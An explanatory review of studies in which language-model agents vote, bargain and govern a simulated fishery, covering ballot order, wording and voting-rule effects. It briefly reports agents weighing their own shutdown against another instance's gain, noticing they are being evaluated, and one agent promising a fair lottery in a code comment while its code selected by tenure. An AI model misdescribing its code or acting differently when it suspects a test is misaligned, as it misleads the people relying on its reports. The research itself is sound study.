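# How language-model agents behave when they vote, negotiate and share resources in simulations

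## What these experiments are and how to read them

In a multi-agent simulation, several language models (text-generating programs like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) take part in a group decision, such as an election, a negotiation or the sharing of a fishery, while another program records what each one does. Often all the participants are copies of one model. Researchers call each participant a language-model agent, which means a language model with a role, a goal, a memory of past events and a set of permitted actions. The protocol is the set of rules for who sees what, who speaks when and how the group decides.

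Social scientists simulated groups on computers long before they used language models, but they had to code every tendency by hand, including when an agent cooperates, whom it talks to and what it remembers. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) write in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* that language models remove this constraint, because a model can produce such behaviour from a description in ordinary language.

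Researchers run these simulations for two purposes, which call for different evidence. Some use the agents as substitutes for human subjects, to learn about people. Others study the agents themselves, because agents may come to vote, bargain or set rules on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) traces proposals for software proxies in politics back to 2005 and lists recent work on agents that vote on behalf of shareholders, attend meetings for absent colleagues or negotiate as delegates. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where agents start from people's views and deliberate for them. In an experiment called Project Deal, agents bargained over real goods. A finding that agents copy one another's votes may be good evidence about such delegates but poor evidence about human voters.

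### From a prompt to a data point

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes the main prompts of GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in one lake. A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. GovSim's prompt opens with a minimal persona, "You are John, a fisherman". A persona is a description of the person or character the agent is to act as. The prompt then gives the names of four colleagues, the size of the fish stock, the income per ton caught ($1,000) and the goal of optimising income over many months. A place, a date and a short list of memories follow these rules. The prompt ends with the task, which is to pick a catch between 0 and 100 tons, reason step by step, and write the number after "Answer:".

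A program picks out that number and treats it as John's action. It collects all five numbers before any agent sees another's, then removes the fish from the lake. If the numbers add up to more than the lake holds, the program distributes the available fish at random, one ton at a time. A mayor then announces every catch, and the agents exchange messages in a group chat, where each speaker names the next one and indicates whether the conversation is over. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so after the chat the program prompts each agent for a sentence worth remembering and includes such notes in later prompts.

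A run lasts twelve such months, or fewer if the fish run out. Piatti and colleagues summarised each run with a few measures, including the months survived, the tons caught per agent and how equally the agents shared the catch. They ran each model five times per scenario, at an estimated 30 cents to 30 dollars a run for the commercial models. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Even if the runs were fully independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a model that succeeded in all five would extend down to just under one half.

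Games with only two moves need much less text. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) assembled each prompt from the rules, the history of earlier rounds and a question. One of his games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Affonso replaced the names of the moves with neutral letters such as J and F, drew the letters at random for each trial and shuffled their order, because a model may favour a word or position regardless of the payoffs.

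### Turning ballots into a winner

Election experiments also need a voting rule, the procedure that turns ballots into an outcome. The choice of rule can decide the election. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
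|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under plurality, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Here B wins with 9 votes, against 8 for A and 6 for C.

Ranked voting uses each voter's whole ranking, and there are several ways to count it. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third. C now wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff instead removes the option with the fewest first places and passes each of its ballots to that voter's next choice. C drops out, four of its ballots go to A and two to B, and A wins by 12 to 11.

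So B, C or A can win with the same 23 opinions. None of them can be called the real winner, because each loses to another in a head-to-head vote: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8.

Approval voting lets each voter mark every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. The table doesn't determine the winner under this rule, because a ranking doesn't show which options a voter finds acceptable. If all 23 voters approve their top two, C wins with 19 marks. If all approve only their favourite, B wins, as it does under plurality. If the four voters with the order C, A, B approve two options and everyone else approves one, A wins with 12.

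When a study reports that its agents "chose" an option, that result depends partly on the voting rule the researcher picked. The rule also affects whether a voter can gain by voting strategically, that is, by misreporting a preference.

### The shared fishery

The lake in GovSim is a common-pool resource, a stock that many can draw on, that regrows, and that is lost if too much is taken. Its arithmetic fits in one line. If S is this month's stock, H the total harvest and K the lake's capacity, then

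next month's stock = min(K, 2 × (S − H)).

The remaining fish double, up to the limit. Take K = 100 tons and five agents. If each catches 10 tons, 50 remain, they double to 100, and the group can go on like this for ever. If each catches 12, the group takes 60 and leaves 40, which grow to 80. Another 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons from a lake that holds 40, and after that there is nothing left to regrow. Two extra tons each have brought the group 160 tons in three months, where restraint would have brought 600 in twelve. (In GovSim the stock counts as collapsed once it falls below 5 tons.)

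At any level up to capacity, the group can take half the stock without shrinking next month's supply, so at 80 tons the limit is 8 tons each. An agreement to take 10 tons each is sustainable when the lake is full but fails after a single bad month. From 80 tons, the stock would fall to 60, then 20, then zero. To bring it from 80 back to 100 in one month, the agents could take at most 6 tons each.

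The dilemma is that one agent gains from overfishing while all of them share the loss. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. The fifth keeps the extra 10 tons, but because the remaining fish double, next month's stock is 20 tons smaller for everyone. Benefiting from others' restraint without holding back oneself is called free-riding. Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 exhausted the resource, but the catch alone doesn't show why. An agent that takes 20 tons may be pursuing its goal selfishly or may have miscalculated the doubling.

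### Preferences that come from the prompt

Human subjects bring their own preferences to an experiment, and the experimenter can pay them real money to make their choices count. In these simulations, the prompt supplies an agent's preferences, such as John the fisherman's goal of earning income or a voter's preference for lower taxes. Such preferences may be nothing more than competent role-play. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that fluent role-play is especially likely to mislead researchers, because they can easily take a transcript that sounds like a voter as evidence of how voters decide.

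Perrault and Wilder (2026) acknowledge in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that their own experiments have to rely on models' willingness to play along with rewards inside the scenario, because it is unclear what models want. Their agents earned fictitious credits, paid 10 credits of upkeep per round and faced shutdown if their balance fell below zero. In one test, an agent could accept its own shutdown so that another instance would gain 10,000 credits. The prompt described the other instance as a full copy of the agent's context and called it either a "continuation" or a "fork". GPT-5.6 Sol accepted at a high rate for a continuation and almost never for a fork. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as regard for others that depends on how close the prompt suggests the two instances are. The result also shows that changing one word can greatly change an agent's choice,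 and they doubt that current models have firm dispositions in this area.

Some agents also remark that the situation is artificial. GLM 5.3 did so in 19 per cent of responses under the basic set-up, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 per cent. Perrault and Wilder treat these rates as a minimum, because even agents that had been told about the evaluation often did not mention it.

The role-play objection is serious for anyone who wants to use simulations to predict human voters. It is much weaker when the aim is to predict how a deployed bargaining agent will behave, because that agent also gets its goal from a prompt. What a model does with an assigned goal in a simulation is therefore close to what the agent's user needs to know.

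### What a result is a result about

Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the persona of a strategic player who aims to maximise its payoff. They varied the format of the persona but not its meaning. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2 per cent of moves when the persona was a paragraph of plain prose and in 23.0 per cent when it was a bulleted list. For DeepSeek-v3.2, the widest gap between any two formats was 7.7 points. The effect of format also depended on the protocol. Switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 points when it played a copy of itself, but by an average of 27 points when it played simple fixed strategies. This evidence suggests that a cooperation rate depends on the model, the prompt and the protocol together, so a study that varies none of them measures only one combination.

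Repeating an experiment with one model measures how much that model's output varies, not how much people vary. Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times and counted each run, rather than each agent, as one observation because agents within a run react to one another. But all 30 runs of GPT-5.2 sample the same system. For the same reason, a thousand agents built on one model are not equivalent to a poll of a thousand citizens. Giving the agents different personas helps only to a limited extent. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* cites work in which agents with distinct political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated.

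How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to claim. An earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), recommends only modest checks when a simulation is used to suggest a hypothesis, stronger ones when it is used to explain why something happens, and the strongest when it is used to guide policy. That scale seems reasonable, and few of the experiments on voting and bargaining agents would pass the checks for guiding policy.

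A model's behaviour in one setting can partly predict its behaviour in another. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-theoretic scenarios. They used each model's choices in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to forecast its choices in scenarios they had held back. The forecasts reached an R² of 0.51 on average and 0.70 at best. R² is the share of the variation that a forecast accounts for, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. An average of 0.51 from so few scenarios is useful, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The study also found that an identical instruction to be "rational" pushed different model families in opposite directions, so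 a prompt that steers one model safely can't be assumed to do the same for another.

Those forecasts used results from some games to predict behaviour in others. Predicting how a deployed agent will behave is a larger step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that studies of strategic behaviour have typically used plain models with a scripted prompt, without the tools and added reasoning steps that working agents have. Real counterparties may also probe for weaknesses, which a copy of the same model does not do.

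Developers have also released newer models than any tested in these experiments. GovSim's results come from the generation of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Affonso's 25 models run from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Perrault and Wilder's are more recent still. Behaviour can change a lot between versions. In Affonso's results, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, and rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 in Google's Flash series.

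## How the order and format of a ballot change the votes

An order effect is a change in choices caused only by the sequence in which the options appear or arrive. Three habits can look alike in the vote count. An agent may favour a position in the list, such as the top, or a label, such as the letter A or the number 7, wherever that label appears. It may also accept the first option to arrive, before seeing the alternatives.

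These biases need different remedies. Shuffling a list doesn't remove a preference for number 7 if each option keeps its number. Neither shuffling nor renumbering helps when an agent decides before it has received all the options.

### Twenty-four projects in Zurich

Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, studied this question with a participatory budget, a vote in which residents decide how a city spends part of its money. In an earlier online experiment, 180 university students had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs in Zurich. The list had 24 projects, one for every combination of four districts, three themes (nature, culture and transport) and two prices. Yang and colleagues gave the same list and voting instructions to 180 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 on LLaMA-2 70B.

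The experiment used four ballot formats. In ordinary approval voting, voters approved as many projects as they liked, and in 5-approval they chose exactly five. In cumulative voting, they spread ten points over the projects. In ranked voting, they ranked their top five, which a Borda count scored from five points down to one. On the ordinary approval ballot, the students approved between 2 and all 24 projects, while LLaMA-2 agents clustered around 7 and the median GPT-4 agent approved 5. On the cumulative ballot, LLaMA-2 agents often assigned more than ten points.

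To compare the resulting rankings of projects, the study used Kendall's tau. Take every pair of projects and check whether two rankings put them in the same order. Then

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If one group ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on the order of two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 1/3. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.81 for 24 projects means about 90 per cent of the 276 pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and 0.45 means about 72 per cent.

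| Kendall's tau between | Students | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the group's own results under different ballot formats (average) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| agents without personas and the students | – | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| agents with personas and the students | – | 0.54 | 0.12 |

The ballot format mattered more for the agents than for the students, and much more for LLaMA-2 than for GPT-4. The students were most consistent on the ranked ballot, where LLaMA-2 was least consistent. GPT-4 did best with points, so a format that suits people may be a poor choice for agents voting on their behalf.

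Yang and colleagues then changed only the presentation of the 5-approval ballot. One version reversed the list, and another kept the order but reversed the ID numbers. When the list was reversed, LLaMA-2's new ranking had a tau of −0.2 with its original one, so about 60 per cent of the pairs switched order. Random variation probably doesn't explain this, because rankings still agreed at above 0.8 after moderate changes to the models' randomness setting. Reversing the numbers disturbed LLaMA-2's ranking less, and two of its top three projects stayed at the top. GPT-4's ranking was disturbed less by reversing the list than by reversing the numbers, which lifted some of its lowest-ranked projects. The agents gave convincing reasons for their votes in every version, so reading individual ballots would not have revealed the problem.

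The study's hypothesis was a primacy effect, a preference for options near the top, but it found no significant correlation between a project's ID number and its final rank. A moderate position effect is still possible, because with 24 projects a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and LLaMA-2's was 0.33 with the reversed list. A correlation would also miss a preference for a few scattered positions, which could change the results without favouring the top. The evidence shows that order affects the votes, but not in a simple pattern that an organiser could correct for.

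### Personas, randomness and diversity

Without personas, all 180 agents on each model received the same prompt, which described a university student in Zurich. GPT-4 agents voted heavily for cycling projects. LLaMA-2 agents gave a children's festival about eleven times as much support as the students did.

Yang and colleagues next wrote a persona for each agent from one student's survey answers about districts, themes and costs. This brought the collective results closer to the students', as the table shows. To compare individual ballots, they used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on at least one. Personas raised it from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-4 and from 0.14 to 0.21 for LLaMA-2. On a five-project ballot, GPT-4's gain means sharing roughly 2.3 projects with the student instead of 1.5, while two random ballots would share about one. GPT-4,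 the better model, still missed more than half of a typical student's choices. It also took the personas too literally, voting for the student's own district and favourite theme more often than the student had. Asking the agents to reason about their interests before voting did not significantly change how closely either model matched the students.

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. The program divides the model's score for each possible next piece of text by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the average distance between GPT-4 ballots (1 minus their Jaccard similarity) from 0.44 to 0.67, but barely changed the match with the students' collective ranking (tau went from 0.39 to 0.37). The added variety came from chance, which does not give agents different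 interests. Chance may weaken a bias that all the agents share, but there is no reason to expect it to remove one.

Yang and colleagues had no human votes on a reversed list, so they could not say whether the agents were more sensitive to order than people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared people and agents on a different task, choosing among songs. When they chose independently, position bias was low for most models and stronger in people. Human elections should therefore not serve as an unbiased standard for judging the agents' sensitivity to order.

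### Position or label?

Reordering options can't show whether a model responds to an option's position or its letter if each position always has the same letter. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) placed the correct answer in each of four positions and found that some models avoided D. Because D was always last, those models may have been avoiding either the letter or the position.

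*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) tried to separate bias toward an option's label from bias toward its position. Removing the labels notably reduced the bias, while shuffling them changed little, and the study concluded that labels were a primary cause. According to *GYROval* (2026), removing the letters cut a standard measure of GPT-3.5's bias from 5.5 to 1.0 on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. The remaining position bias was irregular and depended on the model and the task.

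*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) disputes part of this conclusion. It found that the effect of shuffling varied too widely across models to settle the matter. When it replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, the models still favoured some symbols, in ways that changed unpredictably after a shuffle. Models seem to have preferences for both positions and labels, in proportions that differ by model. An organiser who doesn't know the proportions should randomise the positions and the labels separately.

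Models also differ in which position they favour. In *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the third. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds much less bias in larger models, and finds that adding the words "Let's think step by step" reduces it in almost every model tested. However, *GYROval* warns that neither step-by-step prompting nor telling the model that the options were shuffled eliminates the bias.

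The order can also enter through the form in which an agent has to answer. *FlockVote* (2025) simulated a US presidential election and asked agents to reply in JSON, a structured text format with named fields. Swapping the order of the candidates in that reply format, and nothing else, made the swing agents flip their vote completely. Shuffling the candidates on the ballot is therefore not enough if the answer form keeps a fixed order. (Changes in wording can also move votes, but they are a separate effect.)

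### First in the list and first to arrive

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested list position and arrival order separately in *Magentic Marketplace*. In their simulated market, assistant agents act for customers who want a Mexican meal or a contractor. The assistants search a list of businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay for one.

In the position test, the search returned three identical businesses in varying order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller open model, chose the third business in 57.1 per cent of restaurant searches and 66.7 per cent of contractor searches. An even split would give each position 33.3 per cent.

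The order in which proposals arrived had a far larger effect. Across all the models, assistants accepted the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 reached 100 per cent in some conditions. The effect was mildest when GPT-4.1 was looking for a contractor, but the model still accepted the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

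The two results are consistent if an assistant compares the options it can see but pays as soon as it receives one acceptable offer. That goes against its instructions to find the lowest price among businesses that met every requirement. It may also leave customers worse off. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the value that customers got from the market fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early acceptance contributed, because more conversations with unsuitable businesses make a poor early offer more likely.

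An ordinary ballot puts every option in front of the voter at once, so this effect can't arise there. It can arise when agents deliberate and proposals come in one at a time. A group that adopts the first acceptable motion rewards the fastest proposer. The protocol could instead hold all proposals until a deadline and then show them together in shuffled order. The even choices in the position test suggest that this would work for the stronger models, though not for one like Qwen3-4B. (An early price can also pull later bargaining towards itself, which is a separate effect from accepting the first offer.)

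### Does order only break ties?

Someone who wants to use agents as voters could argue that ballot order matters only when an agent has no reason to prefer either option, so it does no harm.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) showed agents two listings for software tools, such as weather services, and had them call one. When the listings were identical, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini both chose the first tool about 86 per cent of the time and the second about 14 per cent, a gap of 72 percentage points. For nano, the gap was 47 points when the listings were equivalent but worded differently. When only one tool covered the region or language the task needed, nano always chose that tool, and the gap was zero.

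Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price difference it takes to offset an agent's preference for the first option. They showed shopping agents two identical products and raised the price of the first until the agents chose it only half the time. A small premium was enough for these models: 1.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 1.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet, 1.9 per cent for Claude Haiku and 3.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B.

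Tie-breaking does not explain the results for other models in the same test. The premium was 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B still chose the first product more than half the time when it cost 80 per cent more.

Wang also found a large order effect in a choice with a right answer. One tool was described with sales praise but had a numeric limit too low for the task, such as 3 email recipients when the user needed 120. The other tool could do the job. Nano chose the second tool listed 71 percentage points more often than the first. It chose the capable tool in 49 per cent of these trials overall, which implies about 85 per cent when that tool was second and about 14 per cent when it was first. The analysis was added after the data came in, and nano is a small model, but order should not have this effect if it only breaks ties between equally good tools.

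The number of options also affects the answers. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave open models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families questions with 5 to 160 options, only one correct. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models' answers shifted towards the early options. The shift persisted when the researchers reversed the index numbers, which suggests that it depends on position rather than label. With Llama 3.1 8B, a correct answer became harder to recover the later it appeared. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text did not reproduce the pattern, so prompt length alone can't explain it.

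The tie-breaking account therefore holds reasonably well for stronger models choosing between two clearly different options. It fails for weaker models, long lists and difficult comparisons. A ballot with 24 projects and only brief descriptions may involve the last two.

### How a majority vote enlarges a shared lean

A small bias toward the first option can decide an election if all the agents share it, even if it only affects choices between options they otherwise rate equally. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the first of two products in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials. If 101 agents with no other preference between A and B all saw A first, and each independently chose the first option with probability 0.563, A would win a majority about 90 per cent of the time.

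A then receives 57 votes on average and needs 51 to win. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the total varies between elections, is √(101 × 0.563 × 0.437), or about 5 votes, so A wins about 90 per cent of the time. With 1,001 agents, A receives 564 votes on average and needs 501, but the standard deviation is only about 16, so A loses about three elections in 100,000.

The average lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, but the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of the number. Condorcet's jury theorem uses the same arithmetic to show that a large group of independent voters, each right slightly more than half the time, will almost always reach the right decision. When the voters share a bias, adding more of them makes the biased outcome almost certain.

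The figure of 56.3 per cent probably understates how strongly indifferent agents favour the first option, because it averages over many trials in which a marketing claim favoured one product. When the products were identical and cost the same, the first slot won nearly every time on every model. In a group that mixes models, opposite biases may partly cancel. In an exploratory test by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21 per cent of the time, while the OpenAI models and DeepSeek chose it in 80 to 97 per cent of trials. The calculation also assumes that agents do not see one another's votes, since copying would mean the votes were no longer independent.

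A bias toward the first option listed can also overturn a majority's preference if all the agents share it. Suppose that 53 per cent of 1,001 agents would choose B over A if order had no effect, and that being listed first adds 6.3 percentage points to an option's share. If all the agents see A first, A's expected share rises from 47 to 53.3 per cent, and A wins about 98 per cent of the time.

### What counterbalancing can and can't fix

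Counterbalancing means showing the options in different orders equally often. Each agent still leans towards a position, but the leans cancel out across the group. In the example with indifferent agents, if half see A first and half see B first, A's average chance of a vote is (0.563 + 0.437)/2, or exactly 0.5. With 101 agents the split has to be 51 to 50, and if the extra agent sees A first, A wins about 50.5 per cent of elections instead of 90. In the example with a real preference, B now wins about 97 per cent of the time.

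When a ballot has more than two options, an organiser can shuffle them separately for each agent. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) did this for model judges that ranked five responses, although position had only a small effect. Depending on its position in the list, a response came first in 17.9 to 22.4 per cent of 15,000 rankings, compared with the 20 per cent expected if position made no difference.

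Measuring a model's lean towards the first or second option once and subtracting it from later results is risky, because the lean can differ between studies. In Buecheler and colleagues' trials, Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, favoured the first product 60.1 per cent of the time. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used Jev to compare pairs of political statements and found that it favoured the second statement in one study and had almost no overall lean in another.

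Balanced totals can also hide unstable votes. Under counterbalancing, an agent that always picks the first option splits its votes evenly, as an indifferent agent does. In *JEV versus LLMs*, reversing a pair changed the answer in 8.8 per cent of cases in one study and 8.5 per cent in the other, while repeating identical requests changed it in 1.4 per cent. Yet the final scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a test of social bias. Moving the answer options changed the overall abstention rate by 0.21 points, but 7.8 per cent of items switched between an answer and an abstention.

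Such switches may not affect the outcome of a large election, but they matter to a person whose delegate casts one ballot. Counterbalancing the order of options across the electorate still leaves that ballot subject to the order it received. The delegate's program can instead ask the model several times with shuffled options and combine the answers. Lin and colleagues found that this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points with 160 options. Choosing in stages from small groups gave a similar gain. Both methods require more calls to the model.

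Designers can also try to remove the problem from the model itself. *Maya a1* (2026) examines Laya, a decision model that does not generate text. By default, Laya's training scripts kept the options in the order each question listed them. According to a note in its code, the model can learn to favor certain positions this way. The code also contains an unused layout that gives all options the same position marker and prevents the model from using one option to interpret another. Until agents run on models with such a layout, designers can do a simple check on a single delegate by asking it the same question with the options in both orders. If the answers differ, the program can report that the agent has no stable preference and return the decision to the person it represents.

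## How the wording of a question changes the votes

A framing effect is a change in choices caused by a different description of the same options with the same consequences. Many experiments reported as framing effects also change something else. A prompt may give voters new information about what an option will do, change their role by telling them what to care about, or change the proposal itself. Voters can react to any of these changes and still be consistent, but reacting to framing alone is inconsistent because two descriptions of one outcome give no reason to choose differently. *Framing Matters* (2026) notes that research on language models often conflates framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts.

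### Same outcomes, different words

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tests gain and loss wording in four scenarios. In one, a disease threatens 600 people. One option saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so neither is the right answer. The certain option is worded either as a gain, "200 people are saved for certain", or as a loss, "400 people will die for certain". The other three scenarios are similar and involve money, municipal equipment and forest.

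All six models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick) chose the certain option less often when the question was worded in terms of losses, by 27 to 79 percentage points. The share of certain choices fell from 100 to 38 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 84 to 5 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick.

Chandramouli and Gernand then let the models read up to four cards with details such as cost, timing and side effects. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap shrank to 4 points, while GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. The content of the cards may explain why a gap shrank. Most cards gave reasons against the gamble, and the models already chose the certain option nearly every time under the gain wording. Those reasons could therefore raise the certain option's share only under the loss wording, which would narrow the gap even if a model remained as sensitive to wording as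 before.

These six models all answered without a reasoning step, and that seems to matter. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were largely insensitive to whether the choices were worded as gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were highly sensitive to this wording, considerably more so than the people. Comparisons between paired versions of open models suggested that training for mathematical reasoning caused this difference.

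In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models, 20 times per wording, to imagine that everyone alive must choose A or B. In the first wording, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than half choose B. In the second, everyone survives if more than half choose B, but those who chose B die if more than half choose A. The share of answers for B rose from 4.3 per cent under the first wording, which is about individual survival, to 68.8 per cent under the second, which is about everyone's survival.

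The two wordings, which Wang and Zhang call logically equivalent, are equivalent only if the reader fills in some gaps. The wording about individual survival doesn't state what happens to B's supporters if B reaches half. The other wording states that everyone then survives, but not directly that choosing A is always safe. Models may therefore be reacting partly to these omissions, which could explain some of the 64.5-point shift. In an exploratory comparison, the shift was about 76 points in responses without visible reasoning and 25 points in those with it, although the two groups may not contain the same models.

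### A fishery whose members write the laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the agents write laws, vote on them and then have to live under them. The simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, keeps the fishery from GovSim and turns its five agents into a legislature.

After each harvest, the agents discuss the situation, and each may propose a law as a short computer program. The simulation runs the law on a copy of the fishery. If the law breaks a rule of the game, such as creating resources out of nothing, its author gets up to two chances to repair it. Voters then see the law's name, its author, a one-sentence summary and a preview of its immediate effects, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game". A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round. Laws can limit catches, set penalties, move savings between agents or remove an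 agent from the group.

Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round. It can cover a shortfall from savings, but if those run out, it starves and leaves the game for good. Rehm ran the simulation at three levels of scarcity.

| | Abundance | Duress | Fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the lake (tons) | 100 | falls to 65 | falls to 56 |
| Sustainable catch per round, in the end | 50 | 32.5 | 28 |
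| Needed by five agents | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Survival without laws | 52.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Survival with laws | 75.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

In the duress condition, surplus fish from the early rounds can only just cover the later shortage. In the fatal scarcity condition, the lake can feed only four agents in the long run. A community counts as surviving if it lasts all twelve rounds and nobody starves, even if it votes a member out.

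The percentages pool 40 runs, five for each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and Small 4, GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, and Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash. Under abundance, laws raised the number of successful runs from 21 to 30. Rehm matched each run with laws to one without. In 12 pairs only the group with laws survived, and in 3 pairs only the group without them did (p = 0.035). But Rehm ran six such tests, which makes a chance result more likely. After correction for this, the p-value was 0.211, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. Five of the eight models did better with laws, while Mistral Small 4 dropped from three successes in five runs to one. Under duress and fatal scarcity, laws made no detectable difference.

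### Removal laws that agents propose and then reject

The agents did propose removing members. In the standard games with laws, they made 2,171 valid proposals. Catch limits were the most common kind, and 35.4 per cent of them passed. Laws whose preview named someone for removal were the third most common, after welfare laws, at 16.9 per cent of all proposals, but only 1.6 per cent of them passed. When a law contained a removal clause that had not yet taken effect, so the preview named nobody, 7.1 per cent passed.

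Agents draft laws that could save the group and then vote them down, so Rehm calls the vote the bottleneck. But many of the drafts were severe. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 laws that named victims would have removed at least two members at once, often including the agent that drafted the law, although a healthy lake could still feed four. Agents due for removal cast only 6 per cent of their votes in favour, and agents who would have stayed cast only 18 per cent in favour.

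One of those 91 laws did pass. A Sonnet 4.5 agent wrote it when the stock was critically low, and it removed four of the five members, including that agent. The agent promised a fair lottery in a code comment, but the code selected members by how long they had been active. Three of the four agents due for removal voted for the law. The remaining agent lasted until round twelve. In the standard games, this was the only run with laws under fatal scarcity that counted as a success.

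Letting one agent enact laws without a vote did not significantly improve survival, and the group survived in only 6 of 40 runs. It survived in 11 of 40 when the agents could reason at length, and in the same number when they started with 100 units in a shared treasury. All the groups that survived with extended reasoning removed members. With the treasury, ten of the eleven surviving groups kept all five agents because they passed laws to redistribute the reserve.

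The preview also affected how agents voted on removal laws they had written themselves. Almost all of these laws selected members by a rule, so an author could meet its own criteria for removal. Under fatal scarcity and without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own law 66.1 per cent of the time when the preview named only others, and 18.9 per cent when it named the author. The preview gave the author new information about the law's consequences, so this isn't a framing effect.

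### How much of the deferral effect is framing?

Laws passed more often when the removal would happen in the future, but those laws may have differed in other ways too. Rehm therefore put one real law to voters again in controlled versions. When the fish stock falls to a set threshold, this law limits everyone's catch and removes any agent whose last catch and savings total less than 7 tons. On every ballot, one agent had caught 5 tons and the others 7.

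When the threshold was above the current stock, the law removed that agent at once and the preview named it. Voters approved this version on 8.3 per cent of ballots. When the threshold was 10 tons, below the current stock, the law had no immediate effect and there was no preview. Voters approved that version on 54.7 per cent of ballots.

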